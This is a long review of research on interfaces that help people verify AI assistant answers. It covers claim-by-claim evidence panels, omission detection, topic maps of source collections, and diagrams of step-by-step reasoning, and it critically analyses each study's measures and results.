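In *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026), a checker that splits each claim into parts caught more unsupported claims than a single model did, but it also accepted fewer supported ones. The checker, which Hobbs and Hinson's company sells, puts questions about each part to two or three models. On summaries of full-length news articles, it caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims, while one of its component models, judging each summary as a whole, caught 21. The full checker got 15 claims right that this model got wrong, eight of them by reading one sentence at a time and isolating a single wrong detail. On claims from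 Wikipedia, however, it accepted 71% of the supported claims, compared with 88% for the same component model. In a sample of its errors, it had mostly rejected fair paraphrases or did not confirm a claim because a trivial detail was missing.

No page states the last claim, that the family would save $140, so someone has to check it by redoing the arithmetic from the other claims. Software that only looks for matching text may flag the sum even if it is correct, or accept a page as support because it happens to mention savings.

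### Finding and labelling the evidence

Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, describe a panel for researchers who ask an assistant questions about scientific papers. It works as follows:

1. Before anyone asks a question, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lists the claims in each paragraph of the papers. The software attaches sentences from the paper whose cosine similarity to a claim exceeds 0.75.
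2. The user asks a question and a model answers it. A separate request to Gemini splits the answer into claims, each with the evidence that the answer gives for it.
3. The software finds the paper claims closest to the question, and Gemini keeps the relevant ones.
4. Gemini pairs each claim in the answer with a paper claim that means the same thing.
5. The software flags evidence in the answer as possibly unsupported if its similarity to the evidence from the papers is below 0.55.
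6. The panel lists the relevant paper claims that have no partner in the answer as omissions.

The researchers chose the 0.55 threshold by testing it on five examples, and set it low to avoid showing users too many warnings. Like Parambath and colleagues' medical-record viewer, this check would probably miss a single wrong digit in a price. A flag may mean only that the search failed to retrieve the right passage. Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that users can't easily tell whether the assistant made an error or the collection of papers has a gap.

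PaperTrail shows whether a claim has a match, but not whether other passages contradict it. Attribution gradients, developed by Kambhamettu and colleagues, show both supporting and contradicting passages. The system uses OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to read the cited papers in segments of up to 10,000 characters, copy out passages relevant to a claim, and label each as supporting or contradicting it. It searches every paper the answer cites, because the researchers often found important evidence for a claim in papers cited elsewhere in the answer. It also labels passages as first-degree evidence if they report the paper's own findings, or second-degree if they cite someone else's.

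A doctoral student checked the software's labels on the 113 excerpts that participants might see in the experiment and agreed with all the labels for contradicting evidence. For supporting evidence, the student agreed with the software on 73.5% of excerpts, and most disagreements involved text that was on topic but did not specifically support the claim. The degree labels were less reliable. Of the excerpts labelled as first-degree support, only 36.4% contained original data or results, and another 40.0% contained theory, synthesis or interpretation. A reader who counted the excerpts would therefore overestimate how many separate findings supported the claim.

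PaperTrail's published accuracy figures cover only how well it extracts claims, not how often it pairs them correctly or flags the right ones. The software recovered 88% of the claims that people had marked in 50 biomedical abstracts, and 62% of those that an older model had generated from 50 paragraphs. Between 63% and 69% of the claims it extracted matched one on the reference lists, but those lists were incomplete, so some of the unmatched claims were valid.

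That later stage largely determines whether splitting is worthwhile. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved verification when each small claim had its own matching evidence and a reliable label. When the evidence was coarser or the labels were unreliable, splitting could make no difference or make verification worse.

### How far to believe a flag

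Suppose a set of answers contains 200 claims and 20 of them are unsupported, which is close to the 11% rate that Xu and Iqbal measured in Google's AI Overviews. Suppose also that a checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 5% of the 180 supported ones. It then raises 25 flags, of which 16 (64%) are right and 9 are wrong. It marks the other 175 claims as fine, although four of them are unsupported.

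More generally, let *u* be the share of claims that are unsupported, *s* the share of those that the checker catches, and *f* the share of supported claims that it wrongly flags. Then:

share of flags that are right = *us* / (*us* + (1 − *u*)*f*)

The checkers that Hobbs and Hinson tested had much higher values of *f*. Hobbs and Hinson ran their checker on all 29,320 claims in the test set of LLM-AggreFact, a public benchmark that pairs claims with source documents and human labels. In mid-November 2026, the best checkers scored about 79.5% on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims accepted and the share of unsupported claims caught. The table applies the measured rates to the same 200 claims. The decision model is a fast, cheap model that answers fixed questions with a probability instead of writing text.

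| Checker | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims wrongly flagged | Flags raised | Flags that are right | Unsupported claims among those marked fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 80% | 5% | 25 | 64% | 4 of 175 |
| Decision model alone | 66.6% | 10.9% | 33 | 40% | 7 of 167 |
| GauntletScore | 77.2% | 18.1% | 48 | 32% | 5 of 152 |
| Frontier model alone | 79.5% | 20.3% | 52 | 30% | 4 of 148 |

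The frontier model catches about as many unsupported claims as the invented checker, but a reader would have to examine 52 flags instead of 25. The measured rates are averages across 11 very different datasets, so a checker suited to one kind of document may do better. The frontier model's rates come from a sample of 2,992 claims. Hobbs and Hinson point out that false flags take up experts' time and lead people to ignore the checker.

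Improving the assistant makes this problem worse. If only four of the 200 claims were unsupported, the same hypothetical checker would correctly flag about three claims and wrongly flag about ten, so only about a quarter of its flags would be right.

The benchmark also supplies the document for each claim, whereas a panel usually has to find the passage first. If the search missed the evidence for 10% of the 180 supported claims, the checker could wrongly flag those 18 claims even when working as intended.

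Support is also different from truth. If the aquarium's price page is out of date, a claim that repeats it is supported but wrong. A correct claim that the assistant learned in training may have no support in the documents it cites.

### Listing what the answer left out

If the answer leaves out a fact, there are no words to highlight, so the software has to start from the source, decide which facts belong in the answer, and then check whether the answer includes them.

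PaperTrail shows each relevant claim from a paper on a card, which is teal if the answer includes the claim and red if it does not. A bar above the cards shows the share of these claims that the answer includes. If the software found 12 relevant claims and matched nine, for example, three quarters of the bar would be teal. The bar gives every claim equal weight, so an answer could score well and still omit a crucial qualification. A good short answer would also produce many red cards, because it has to leave some claims out.

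Software is much better at finding false additions than omissions. In *One note in three* (2026), a study of AI tools that write up medical consultations, language models compared notes with transcripts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.79 and 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but between 0.50 and 0.63 for notes with missing content.

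Listing the facts and then checking the note for each one catches some omissions with few false alarms. This method flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 2.7% of the clean ones, and it named the missing fact each time. A single prompt that carried out the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2% of these groups, respectively, at roughly a tenth of the cost per note. But it produced only a score, which is little use in a panel because the reader still has to find out what is missing. Even at the higher detection rate, nearly two thirds of the notes with an omission would carry no warning.

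Deciding what belongs in the answer is much of the difficulty. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes software that learns which sentences in medical records clinicians tend to include in their own summaries. The software then lists similar sentences that an AI-written summary doesn't cover. Two doctors reviewed its lists for 25 hospital admissions. They confirmed an average of 5.6 clinically meaningful omissions per summary, counting any that at least one doctor confirmed, compared with 3.3 for a pipeline that relied on a language model throughout. These counts don't show how many omissions the software missed.

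Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, assume that someone has already chosen the fact to look for, and test whether a summary depends on it. Their software changes the fact in the source and measures how much less probable a language model then finds the same summary:

dependence = average log probability of the summary's words given the original source − the same average given the altered source

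Suppose the aquarium's page lists a child's ticket at $20, and the software changes this to $25. This should make a summary less probable if it includes the $20 price. If the probability barely changes, that suggests the summary leaves the price out.

On 80 pairs of summaries, one with the chosen fact and one without, this method scored between 0.76 and 0.83 with four models, where 0.5 is chance. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.64. But rewording a source without changing its meaning also affects the probabilities. After Karkehabadi and colleagues subtracted that effect, the scores fell to between 0.59 and 0.62, so much of the apparent success may come from sensitivity to wording.

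### Less trust, but no more editing

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail on researchers and engineers at NASA. Each person edited two Gemini-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on Mars exploration, and the other defended one of those papers against criticism. Participants used PaperTrail for one draft and a simpler panel for the other, in random order. The simpler panel also had source links, and clicking a highlighted sentence in an answer showed the exact source text.

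The researchers analysed data from 26 of the 38 participants. They excluded the other 12 for rushing through without using the panel, entering gibberish, or reporting that slow responses had stopped them from engaging with the information. They made these exclusions without looking at the main results, but doing so removed some of the people whom the delays affected most.

| Average | Simpler panel | PaperTrail |
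|---|---|---|
| Trust in the language model (out of 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |
| Confidence in the edited text (out of 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| Reliance (1 = no edits) | 0.73 | 0.75 |

The drops in trust and usability were statistically significant, but the differences in confidence and reliance were not. It is unclear whether the lower trust was justified, because nobody assessed the answers' accuracy. Red cards might lower trust even when an answer leaves out only minor points. The researchers also note that people may have rated the interface and the language model together, although the questionnaire asked only about the model.

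The reliance score measures how much of the draft a person left unchanged. It uses the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, counted here in words. With *x* as the draft and *y* as the edited text:

reliance = 1 − distance(*x*, *y*) / (number of words in the longer text)

Before counting, the software removes common words such as "the" and "so", keeps negations, and reduces the remaining words to their basic forms, so "costs" and "cost" count as the same word. The sentence "A child's ticket costs $30, so the pass saves $140" becomes seven items: child, ticket, cost, 30, pass, save and 140. Changing $30 to $20 and $140 to $100 takes two substitutions, so reliance is 1 − 2/7 = 0.71.

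That edit corrects the sentence, but the formula counts edits regardless of whether they are right. Someone who wrongly changed the figures to $35 and $160 would also score 0.71, as would someone who kept both wrong figures but replaced "ticket" with "admission" and "saves" with "spares".

The score also depends on the draft's length. If a 300-word draft has 180 words left after this preparation, a person who corrects the same two numbers and changes nothing else scores 1 − 2/180 = 0.99. That is almost the same score as blind acceptance, even if those were the only errors in the draft. The flat reliance scores therefore show that PaperTrail did not noticeably change how much people edited, but not whether they corrected more errors. The researchers did not grade the edited texts.

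Participants' comments suggest why more caution did not lead to more editing. The instructions suggested about 20 minutes per task, and more than half the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." An answer with its evidence took around 90 seconds to appear. People using PaperTrail sent about four messages on average, so they could have spent about six of their 20 minutes waiting, although answers to suggested questions were ready in advance.

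The panel also had to share the screen with a chat window, the instructions and the text editor. One person using a small laptop called it "cluttered", with windows that showed only a line or two at a time. Participants clicked more often with PaperTrail (12.5 times on average, compared with 8.3), but the difference was not significant, and extra clicks can come from confusion as easily as from checking.

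With the simpler panel, people who trusted the model more also edited less (a correlation of 0.57), but with PaperTrail, trust and editing were almost unrelated (0.06). Perhaps people using PaperTrail edited in response to particular claims rather than their general view of the model, but the sample of 26 is too small to rely much on this difference.

### Following one claim to its evidence

Attribution gradients reveal evidence in stages, so that each click helps the reader judge whether the next is worthwhile (a stronger information scent). Clicking a cited sentence opens its claims. Selecting a claim shows bars that count the supporting and contradicting excerpts, divided into first-degree and second-degree evidence. The reader can then open the excerpts and their source papers.

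If the excerpt cites another study, the reader can also unfold excerpts from that study. Suppose an answer cites a review article for the claim that brainstorming with AI makes people's ideas less diverse. The review may only mention someone else's experiment. The reader can unfold that citation to see who took part in the experiment and what the researchers measured.

In the experiment described earlier, in which 15 students rewrote claims from memory, all 15 opened second-degree excerpts, and 12 unfolded at least one to see the study behind it. The students opened an excerpt within its paper a median of 20 times. With ChatDOC, the comparison chatbot, they opened a median of two papers.

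Claims rewritten with the gradients scored more than a point higher for overall quality and factual correctness. The gap was largest for the specificity of the evidence, at 3.80 compared with 2.40. The amount of evidence did not differ significantly, so people seem to have used evidence more precisely without citing much more of it. One grader, who did not know which tool people had used, gave all these scores.

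People also did better on a memory test after using the gradients, answering 51.3% of questions about the evidence correctly, compared with 17.3% after using the chatbot. The test favoured the gradients because the researchers took its questions from the list of evidence that the gradients displayed. A chatbot user who had read different passages would have done badly however good their memory. The grades for the rewritten claims are better evidence because people in both conditions could draw on anything they had read.

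Showing contradictions separately may also have helped. Eight rewritten claims mentioned evidence on both sides, and participants wrote six of these using the gradients. One participant said they had to think up the opposing questions themselves when using the chatbot. Another said that scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement". However, the gradients draw only on papers that the answer cites, so if the assistant chose one-sided sources, the evidence counts will be one-sided too.

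### Leaving weak claims out of a decision

A panel can also use the evidence labels to control what the assistant does next. *Criticality* (Chang, Srinivasan and Palani, 2026) describes a system that helps people make decisions from a long report. It compares each assumption, viewpoint and conclusion with passages in the report and grades each passage as strong support, weak support, neutral, weak contradiction or strong contradiction. By default, the system switches off claims that have contradicting evidence or too little support, and later steps use only the claims that are switched on.

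In one illustration, a student uses a 290-page report on the future of jobs to choose a career. The system has switched off an assumption about how quickly people can master technical skills, because a chart in the report weakly contradicts it. The student opens the chart, decides that his own circumstances matter more than the average in the report, and switches the assumption back on. If he had overlooked the greyed-out assumption, his advice would have ignored it. A wrong label can therefore do more harm in this system than in a panel that only displays evidence, because it can remove a sound claim from the reasoning that follows.

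Thirteen people each made one decision with Criticality and another with ChatGPT 5 Pro, and wrote a rationale for each. Raters who did not know which system people had used judged the rationales written with Criticality to be better, and participants often preferred Criticality. Besides its evidence labels, Criticality let people edit its goals and assumptions, suggested improvements to its reasoning, and scored their options in a table. Chang and colleagues compared the complete systems, so the labels may have contributed a lot or very little to the gain.

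### Why the results differ

The experiments asked people to do different things and compared the panels with different alternatives.

| Study | Task | Compared with | What the researchers measured | Result with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Edit a 300-word draft about four papers | Links that show the exact source text | Amount of editing | No significant change |
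| Kambhamettu and colleagues | Study one claim for ten minutes, then rewrite it | A chatbot that answers questions about the papers | Quality of the rewritten claim | Higher |
| Chang and colleagues | Make a decision from a report and explain it | ChatGPT 5 Pro | Quality of the explanation | Higher |

Focusing on one claim removes much of the work of oversight. The students using attribution gradients knew which claim to examine and had ten minutes for it. PaperTrail's users had to decide which parts of a 300-word draft to examine, ask useful questions about unfamiliar papers, and apply what they learned to the draft. The students also had to write something, while PaperTrail's users could leave the draft unchanged, as at least one did.

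The measures also capture different stages. Rewriting a claim well requires understanding the evidence, whereas an edit-distance score records whether someone altered the text. PaperTrail's users may have understood the papers better but run out of time to edit, or made a few valuable corrections that barely affected the score. Grading their drafts the way Kambhamettu and colleagues graded the rewritten claims would help settle this, and Martin-Boyle and colleagues recommend such a test.

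PaperTrail also had less room to improve on its alternative, which already let users see the source text for a sentence with one click. ChatDOC users had to think of questions before they saw relevant passages. In Chang and colleagues' example, ChatGPT's citations pointed to the whole 290-page report.

The researchers processed the papers for the attribution gradients before the students arrived, with some manual help, because they wanted to estimate how useful the design could be at its best. They describe the software as too slow for existing answer engines. PaperTrail analysed new questions while people waited, so its results include the effect of a delay that the students did not face.

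## Maps of topics and subtopics

A topic map usually starts from the material the assistant could draw on, unlike a claim-by-claim panel, which starts from what the assistant wrote. Software sorts documents, or pieces of the assistant's answers, into groups, names each group, and arranges the groups as a tree, a mind map or a treemap (a rectangle divided into smaller ones). The user opens a branch to reach the detail. In the aquarium example, the family might see "Animals", "Tickets" and "School visits", open "Tickets", and find the price page.

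Maps of topics and subtopics follow a rule from Shneiderman's *The Eyes Have It* (1996): "Overview first, zoom and filter, then details-on-demand". The user sees the whole collection, zooms in on one part, hides what is irrelevant, and opens single items only when needed. Shneiderman called the rule only a starting point for designers. In oversight, an overview might help the user see that the assistant read the wrong documents, which is hard to tell from the answer and its citations.

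### How software builds the map

Researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Davis, built a prototype that adds a treemap to a workplace chatbot. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *VizCopilot*, describe how it works:

1. The software turns each email, file, calendar event and chat message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. It sorts the items into a fixed number of broad topics, and GPT-4o names each one.
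3. Within each topic, it reduces every list to two coordinates and looks for dense clumps of points. Each clump becomes a subtopic, which GPT-4o also names. Items outside the clumps get no subtopic.
4. The treemap gives each topic a rectangle and draws every item inside it as a circle.

The size of a rectangle depends only on how many items it holds:

share of the map = items in the topic / items in the collection

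If an aquarium's website had 200 pages, with 90 about animals and 6 about tickets, "Tickets" would fill 3% of a map that sized topics by page count, even if those six pages held everything a visiting family needed.

When the user asks a question, the software highlights the items the assistant retrieved and leaves the others visible, so the user can also see what the assistant did not read. The user can open a subtopic to see an AI-written summary of its relevant items, and then open individual files. The user can also drag a subtopic into the chat to have the assistant use that material for the next answer.

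Other maps grow as the assistant works. *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (Jiang, Shao and colleagues, 2024) introduced Co-STORM, in which several AI agents search the web and discuss a topic while the user watches or joins in. To place each new piece of information on a mind map, the software shortlists the concepts that best match the question behind the search, and a language model picks one. Once a concept holds more than ten pieces, the model creates subtopics and redistributes the contents. The software then deletes concepts with nothing under them and collapses any that have only one subtopic. If the user asks for a written report, the map becomes its outline.

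### What people did with VizCopilot

Lee and colleagues recruited 14 designers, engineers and researchers who had used Microsoft 365 Copilot. They worked with about 10,000 items invented for a fictional company of 1,000 employees. The researchers let the data include flaws found in real company files, such as inconsistent terms and different employees with the same name.

Each person used a chat-only assistant for 15 to 20 minutes and then VizCopilot for about as long. They did three tasks with each tool: summarise everything about a subject such as product design, explain who a named employee was, and report what the company had done in an area such as marketing.

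With chat alone, people who doubted an answer had few ways to check it. Some repeated the question to see whether the answer changed, or asked "Do you know anything about marketing?" to try to reach the underlying data, but these tactics mostly failed. With VizCopilot, people typically skimmed the answer and compared it with the topics the software had highlighted. If they had asked about marketing and the topic "AI Companion Marketing" was not highlighted, they could see at once that something was missing. Most people also dragged subtopics into the chat, and they reported noticeably better answers afterwards.

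In a harder error, the assistant retrieved the right files but treated the employees who shared a name as one person. The overview looked correct, but ten of the 14 participants spotted the mistake in the file view, which showed the separate records.

People checked less when a question felt simple, but Lee and colleagues found that such questions were often not simple. Some people also distrusted the subtopic summaries. One participant said, "I just don't trust a summary," and wanted the system to point to the exact file instead.

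Lee and colleagues call VizCopilot a design probe, meaning a prototype for learning how people respond to an idea. A probe can show that people are able to read a treemap, which errors they notice with it, and where they get stuck, but not how many more errors they catch than they would without it. All participants used the chat-only version first, so they already knew the fictional company when they reached VizCopilot. The paper doesn't report how many people noticed the name error with chat alone, or how many correct answers people doubted. Ten successes among 14 participants are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 45% to 88%. The researchers used their questionnaire to prompt discussion in interviews and did not analyse the scores, so the reported gains in trust and confidence are based on what participants said.

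### Exploration, understanding and preference

Earlier studies mainly tested whether maps help people explore. *Sensecape* (2023) presented a canvas where a language model's answers appear as boxes the user can arrange. Zooming out shortens each answer to a summary and then to keywords. Double-clicking a box opens a new canvas for that subtopic, and a separate view shows all the canvases as a hierarchy. Twelve people each spent 20 minutes exploring a topic with Sensecape and 20 minutes with a chatbot beside a plain canvas.

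Twelve participants wrote about as many prompts with Sensecape as with a simpler system, but they had an average of 68.3 concepts on their canvases with Sensecape and 22.8 with the other. The measure probably favoured Sensecape, because its answers appeared on the canvas automatically, while users of the simpler system had to move text there themselves. Results also varied widely between people (a standard deviation of 49.1). Nine participants preferred Sensecape for understanding a topic in depth, but for a broad understanding six preferred the simpler system and five preferred Sensecape. The researchers deliberately left out source links, which they thought would distract people, so participants had no built-in way to check the model's statements.

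*Graphologue* (2023) turned each paragraph of a GPT-4 answer into a diagram of concepts joined by labelled lines. Seven experienced ChatGPT users tried it while preparing an imaginary lecture and found the diagrams useful for seeing how ideas connect. The study had no comparison system, and all seven chose a subject they already knew.

In Co-STORM's evaluation, ten volunteers compared it with Google Search and nine compared it with a chatbot. Seven people in each group preferred Co-STORM overall. Participants rated it significantly higher than either alternative for turning up unexpected information. These results cover the whole system, including the agents' discussion, so they do not show what the mind map contributed. Participants also judged 80 snapshots of the map and found that it tracked the discussion accurately in 71% of them.

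The largest of these studies, *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025), measured how well 120 people understood a large collection of either US congressional bill summaries or invented science-fiction stories. Participants answered questions about the collection first from their own knowledge and then with a list of topics. One group got keyword lists from an older statistical method, two got topics written by a language model using systems called TopicGPT and LLooM, and the fourth approved or revised a model's suggestions using the researchers' own system, BASS.

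Answers improved in every group, and most automatic measures showed no significant difference between the groups. Every group also had a search bar the second time, and none had the search bar alone, so the topics may not explain all of the improvement. When human judges compared pairs of answers, they most often preferred those written with BASS. The two fully automatic systems beat the keyword lists on the bills, but TopicGPT did badly on the stories.

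Later studies have mostly returned to users' ratings. In *MindTrellis* (2026), 12 students prepared slides with an editable map and with a fixed one drawn by the software. For organising information, they gave the editable map a median of 7 out of 7 and the fixed one 4.5. *TreeReader* (2025), which arranges AI summaries of an academic paper as a tree, reported lower mental effort among five readers. In *VisCanvas* (2026), 20 people compared a map-like interface with a linear chat for exploring data, and said which was easier and which they preferred. People often like an overview of an agent's work too. Participants most preferred a design with a bird's-eye view among the early ones that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tried.

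| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Error detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sensecape* | 12 | Exploration and preference | Not measured |
| *Graphologue* | 7 | Perceived usefulness | Not measured |
| Jiang and colleagues | 19 | Perceived breadth and depth, preference | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | 120 | Understanding | Not measured |
| Lee and colleagues | 14 | Behaviour and comments | Ten people spotted one error, with no comparison figure |
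| *MindTrellis* | 12 | Perceived understanding and ease of use | Not measured |

None of these studies tested whether opening subtopics helps people catch an assistant's errors. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the answers, giving some people a map and others a plain list of the same documents, and counting both the errors each group catches and the correct answers it rejects.

### Misleading names

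Users often see only a group's name before deciding whether to open it, so a bad name can hide good evidence. For example, if the software puts an aquarium's children's prices in a group with several pages about class trips and names it "School visits", a family looking for those prices would have no reason to open it.

Topic names can be too broad to guide anyone. For the 2,000 science-fiction stories in the study by Li and colleagues, TopicGPT produced only one main topic, "Science and Technology", with three subtopics. Names can also be invented, as when TopicGPT proposed a topic on agriculture for a collection of mathematics problems. A topic with a reasonable name can still contain the wrong documents. Users found a document about Medicaid, the US health programme, under LLooM's topic "Environmental Efforts".

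VizCopilot names a large topic from a sample of its items, so the name may not fit the rest. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) warns against relying on the titles of highly cited papers, because these papers are often unlike the rest of their group. Names based on key terms from across the group were more reliable.

Some systems do well on simpler material. In *Reasoning-Based Refinement of Unsupervised Text Clusters with LLMs* (2026), human judges agreed with about 90% of the themes that language models assigned to posts on the social network Bluesky. But errors accumulate as a topic tree gets deeper. If software independently chose the right branch 90% of the time at each of three levels, it would misfile about 27% of the documents (1 − 0.9³).

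A better test of a group is whether people can use it. In *ProxAnn* (Hoyle and Boyd-Graber, 2025), people read some of a group's documents, work out the category, and apply it to other documents. If their choices do not match the software's, the group is a poor guide to its contents.

### Missing branches

A branch missing from a topic map, like a fact missing from an answer, is easy to overlook. Psychologists found the same effect in fault trees, which are diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In *Fault trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) reported that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out".

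An "all other" branch only partly makes up for causes left out of a fault tree. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) found that when researchers removed branches, people moved only part of the probability of those causes to "all other", though they should have moved all of it. A major reason was that causes not shown came to mind less easily. People might likewise underestimate how much belongs in an "Other" group on a topic map.

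VizCopilot partly avoids this by displaying items that the assistant did not retrieve, but it can only display items in the collection. If the aquarium's price page was never collected, the map has no unlit circle for it. Co-STORM's cleaning step hides gaps by removing empty concepts from the map. A branch labelled "Child's ticket price: nothing found" would be more informative for the family than leaving the branch out.

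People can see a gap in a display and still misjudge its cause. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) describes a study in which 14 practitioners questioned databases through an assistant that showed its queries and results as diagrams and tables. When the assistant wrongly found no security flaws for Google Chrome, one participant reasoned that a well-supported browser "probably doesn't have any vulnerabilities". Participants often believed wrong answers and cited the visual displays as a reason, although the researchers had warned them all that the assistant made mistakes. The study did not use topic maps, but an empty branch on one could lead people to reason the same way.

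Diagrams can leave out relationships as well as topics. In a technical test of Graphologue on 50 answers, GPT-4's diagrams omitted 21% of the relationships stated in the text, and still omitted 9% after a self-correction step. The original text stayed on screen, so readers could find the missing relationships, but they had to read the text that the diagram was meant to simplify.

### The assistant's framing

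People can also infer from a map what the subject consists of and which parts matter. Fischhoff and colleagues found that splitting a branch in two made it seem more important. A treemap with "Discounts", "Memberships" and "Special offers" might therefore make savings seem more important than one with a single "Prices" branch, even if both held the same pages.

*Graphologue* acknowledges that text leaves readers freer than diagrams do to form their own structure. Some of its participants struggled when a diagram did not match how they thought about the topic. *Ptolemy* (2026), which tested tree and map views of data analyses, likewise found that people worked better when the display fitted their own way of thinking. However, a good fit may make a map easier to use without making it more accurate.

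*Who's Sense is This?* (2026) argues that a quick, well-organised result tempts people to adopt the AI's structure directly, and notes that researchers have paid little attention to overreliance in this kind of work. Li and colleagues saw a mild form of overreliance when people answered questions about the bills, as 13% of those using TopicGPT copied topic descriptions word for word. This copying made the group's answers look more consistent, and the researchers had intended consistency as a sign of success.

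Users who can edit the map can resist its framing. Users of MindTrellis could add, move and delete topics, and one with a background in finance added a branch on investment, which the source documents did not cover. But editing takes effort, and people may just approve what the model suggests. BASS users accepted 93% of its suggested topics for the bills and 62% for the stories. The study did not test whether users rejected the right topics, so the lower figure may reflect worse suggestions as much as closer scrutiny.

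## Showing the assistant's reasoning as steps or a diagram

A topic map shows what material an assistant had, but not how it used that material to reach an answer. Many assistants write out their reasoning, and a panel can show that text unchanged, break it into steps or draw it as a diagram. The reader can then check one step at a time. This works best when the text contains everything needed to check the answer, as it does in most school mathematics. In the aquarium example, a diagram could connect the $30 ticket price to the $440 total, but the family would still have to find out that the assistant had guessed the price.

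### How written reasoning becomes a diagram

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns worked solutions into interactive pages. A language model labels the parts of a solution: the facts given in the problem, the steps, the formulas, the calculations, the named quantities and the result. Another request to a model combines the labelled text with a fixed template to produce the page. Because every page starts from the same labels, the software can show one solution in several formats without changing its content.

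One of their problems concerns a bathroom with ten 6-inch tiles along its width and twenty along its length. The question is how many square feet it covers, and the solution goes like this:

1. The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches, and 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet.
2. The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches, and 120 ÷ 12 = 10 feet.
3. The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

The tile counts and the 6 inches are facts, the 5 feet and 10 feet are named quantities, and the 50 square feet is the result. Now suppose the solution divides the width by 10 instead of 12. The width becomes 6 feet and the area 60 square feet. A reader would meet this mistake differently in each format:

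- With interactive steps, the reader moves through the solution one step at a time. A panel on the left keeps the problem and a short summary in view, and the width has the same colour wherever it appears.
- With code-like lines, the reader sees something like "width_feet = width_inches / 10", and a list of current values updates as each line runs.
- With a graph, each quantity is a box and the arrows between boxes are operations. A reader who doubts the 60 square feet can follow the arrows back to the 6 feet, and from there to the 60 inches.

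None of the formats marks the division as wrong. The reader still has to know that a foot has 12 inches.

### What students caught

Zhou and colleagues randomly assigned 125 undergraduates to plain text or one of the three interactive formats. Each student judged ten explanations, with no time limit, and had to name the faulty step in any they rejected.

| Format | Explanations judged correctly | Faulty step identified | Seconds per explanation |
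|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Code-like lines | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The figures in the first column cover all ten explanations each student saw, nine wrong and one right, though the paper's abstract presents them as error detection. Of the 500 explanations in the pool, 450 contained a planted error. A student who rejected all ten without reading them would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged.

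The figures do still show that students caught more errors with the graph. If *d* is the error detection rate and *a* is accuracy on right explanations, then:

accuracy = 0.9*d* + 0.1*a*

Since *a* is between 0 and 100%, *d* is between (accuracy − 0.1) / 0.9 and accuracy / 0.9. That gives 71% to 82% for plain text and 84% to 95% for the graph, so the graph group had the higher detection rate regardless of how it judged the right explanations. The ranges for interactive steps (78% to 90%) and code-like lines (81% to 92%) overlap the plain-text range.

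The rates for identifying the faulty step are better evidence, because participants can't locate the mistake by rejecting everything. All three interactive formats did significantly better than plain text on this measure and on overall accuracy. They did not differ significantly from one another in accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show that a graph is better than coloured steps.

The experiment also provides very little evidence on whether these formats help people accept right answers. Each student saw only one right explanation, so each group made only about 31 such judgements, and even a 20-point difference between two groups could be chance. Suppose that plain-text readers caught 75% of errors and accepted 60% of right explanations, while graph readers caught 90% and accepted 46%. These invented rates reproduce both groups' published accuracy. But with an assistant that was right 90%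 of the time, overall accuracy would be 61.5% with plain text and 50.4% with the graph. Repeating the experiment with mostly right explanations would show whether the graph makes people better at telling right from wrong or just more likely to reject explanations.

The evidence that interactive formats make checking faster is weak. Average checking times were up to seven seconds shorter than with plain text, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The paper also reports the same test statistic for accuracy, identifying the faulty step and time. This is probably a copying mistake, so it is safer to rely on the comparisons between pairs of formats.

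The interactive formats also shared several features that plain text lacked, such as coloured quantities, a summary of the problem and a layout that kept the problem in view. Any of these could account for much of the gain. Colour alone seems an unlikely explanation, because students caught fewer errors with highlighted chain of thought. Zhou's students may have read more closely because they had to name the faulty step, but the plain-text group had to name it too.

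The problems came from a collection written for children and included all the information needed, so the undergraduates could have solved them unaided. The steps in a medical answer, however, depend on facts that the reader may have to look up. The step diagram that Villavicencio and colleagues tested on medical answers did not help people catch more errors.

### Long traces

Reasoning models, which write at length before they answer, produce far more text than the four to seven steps in Zhou's explanations. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites one small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on mathematics questions. Much of this text can be repetition. In one example, a model has to work out how much more money Betty needs for a $100 wallet if she has half the price, her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give twice as much as her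 parents. The model adds up the money and finds that she needs $5 more. It then recalculates, rereads the wording and sets up an equation, getting $5 each time.

ReTrace splits such a trace at its line breaks and numbers the pieces. Gemini 2.5 Pro then groups consecutive pieces into four phases: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. It also divides each phase into smaller parts, such as "Try Alternative", and summarizes each phase and part. Readers can open a phase to see its parts, then open a part to read the original text.

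Felder and colleagues built two displays from this structure. One fills the screen with a block for each phase. The other is a timeline on which phases with more steps take up more room. They also tried a graph with boxes and arrows, but dropped it after four experts tested the designs. In dense traces, lines crossed and readers had to search for the next step. A graph may therefore suit a short calculation like the bathroom problem much better than a long trace with a lot of backtracking.

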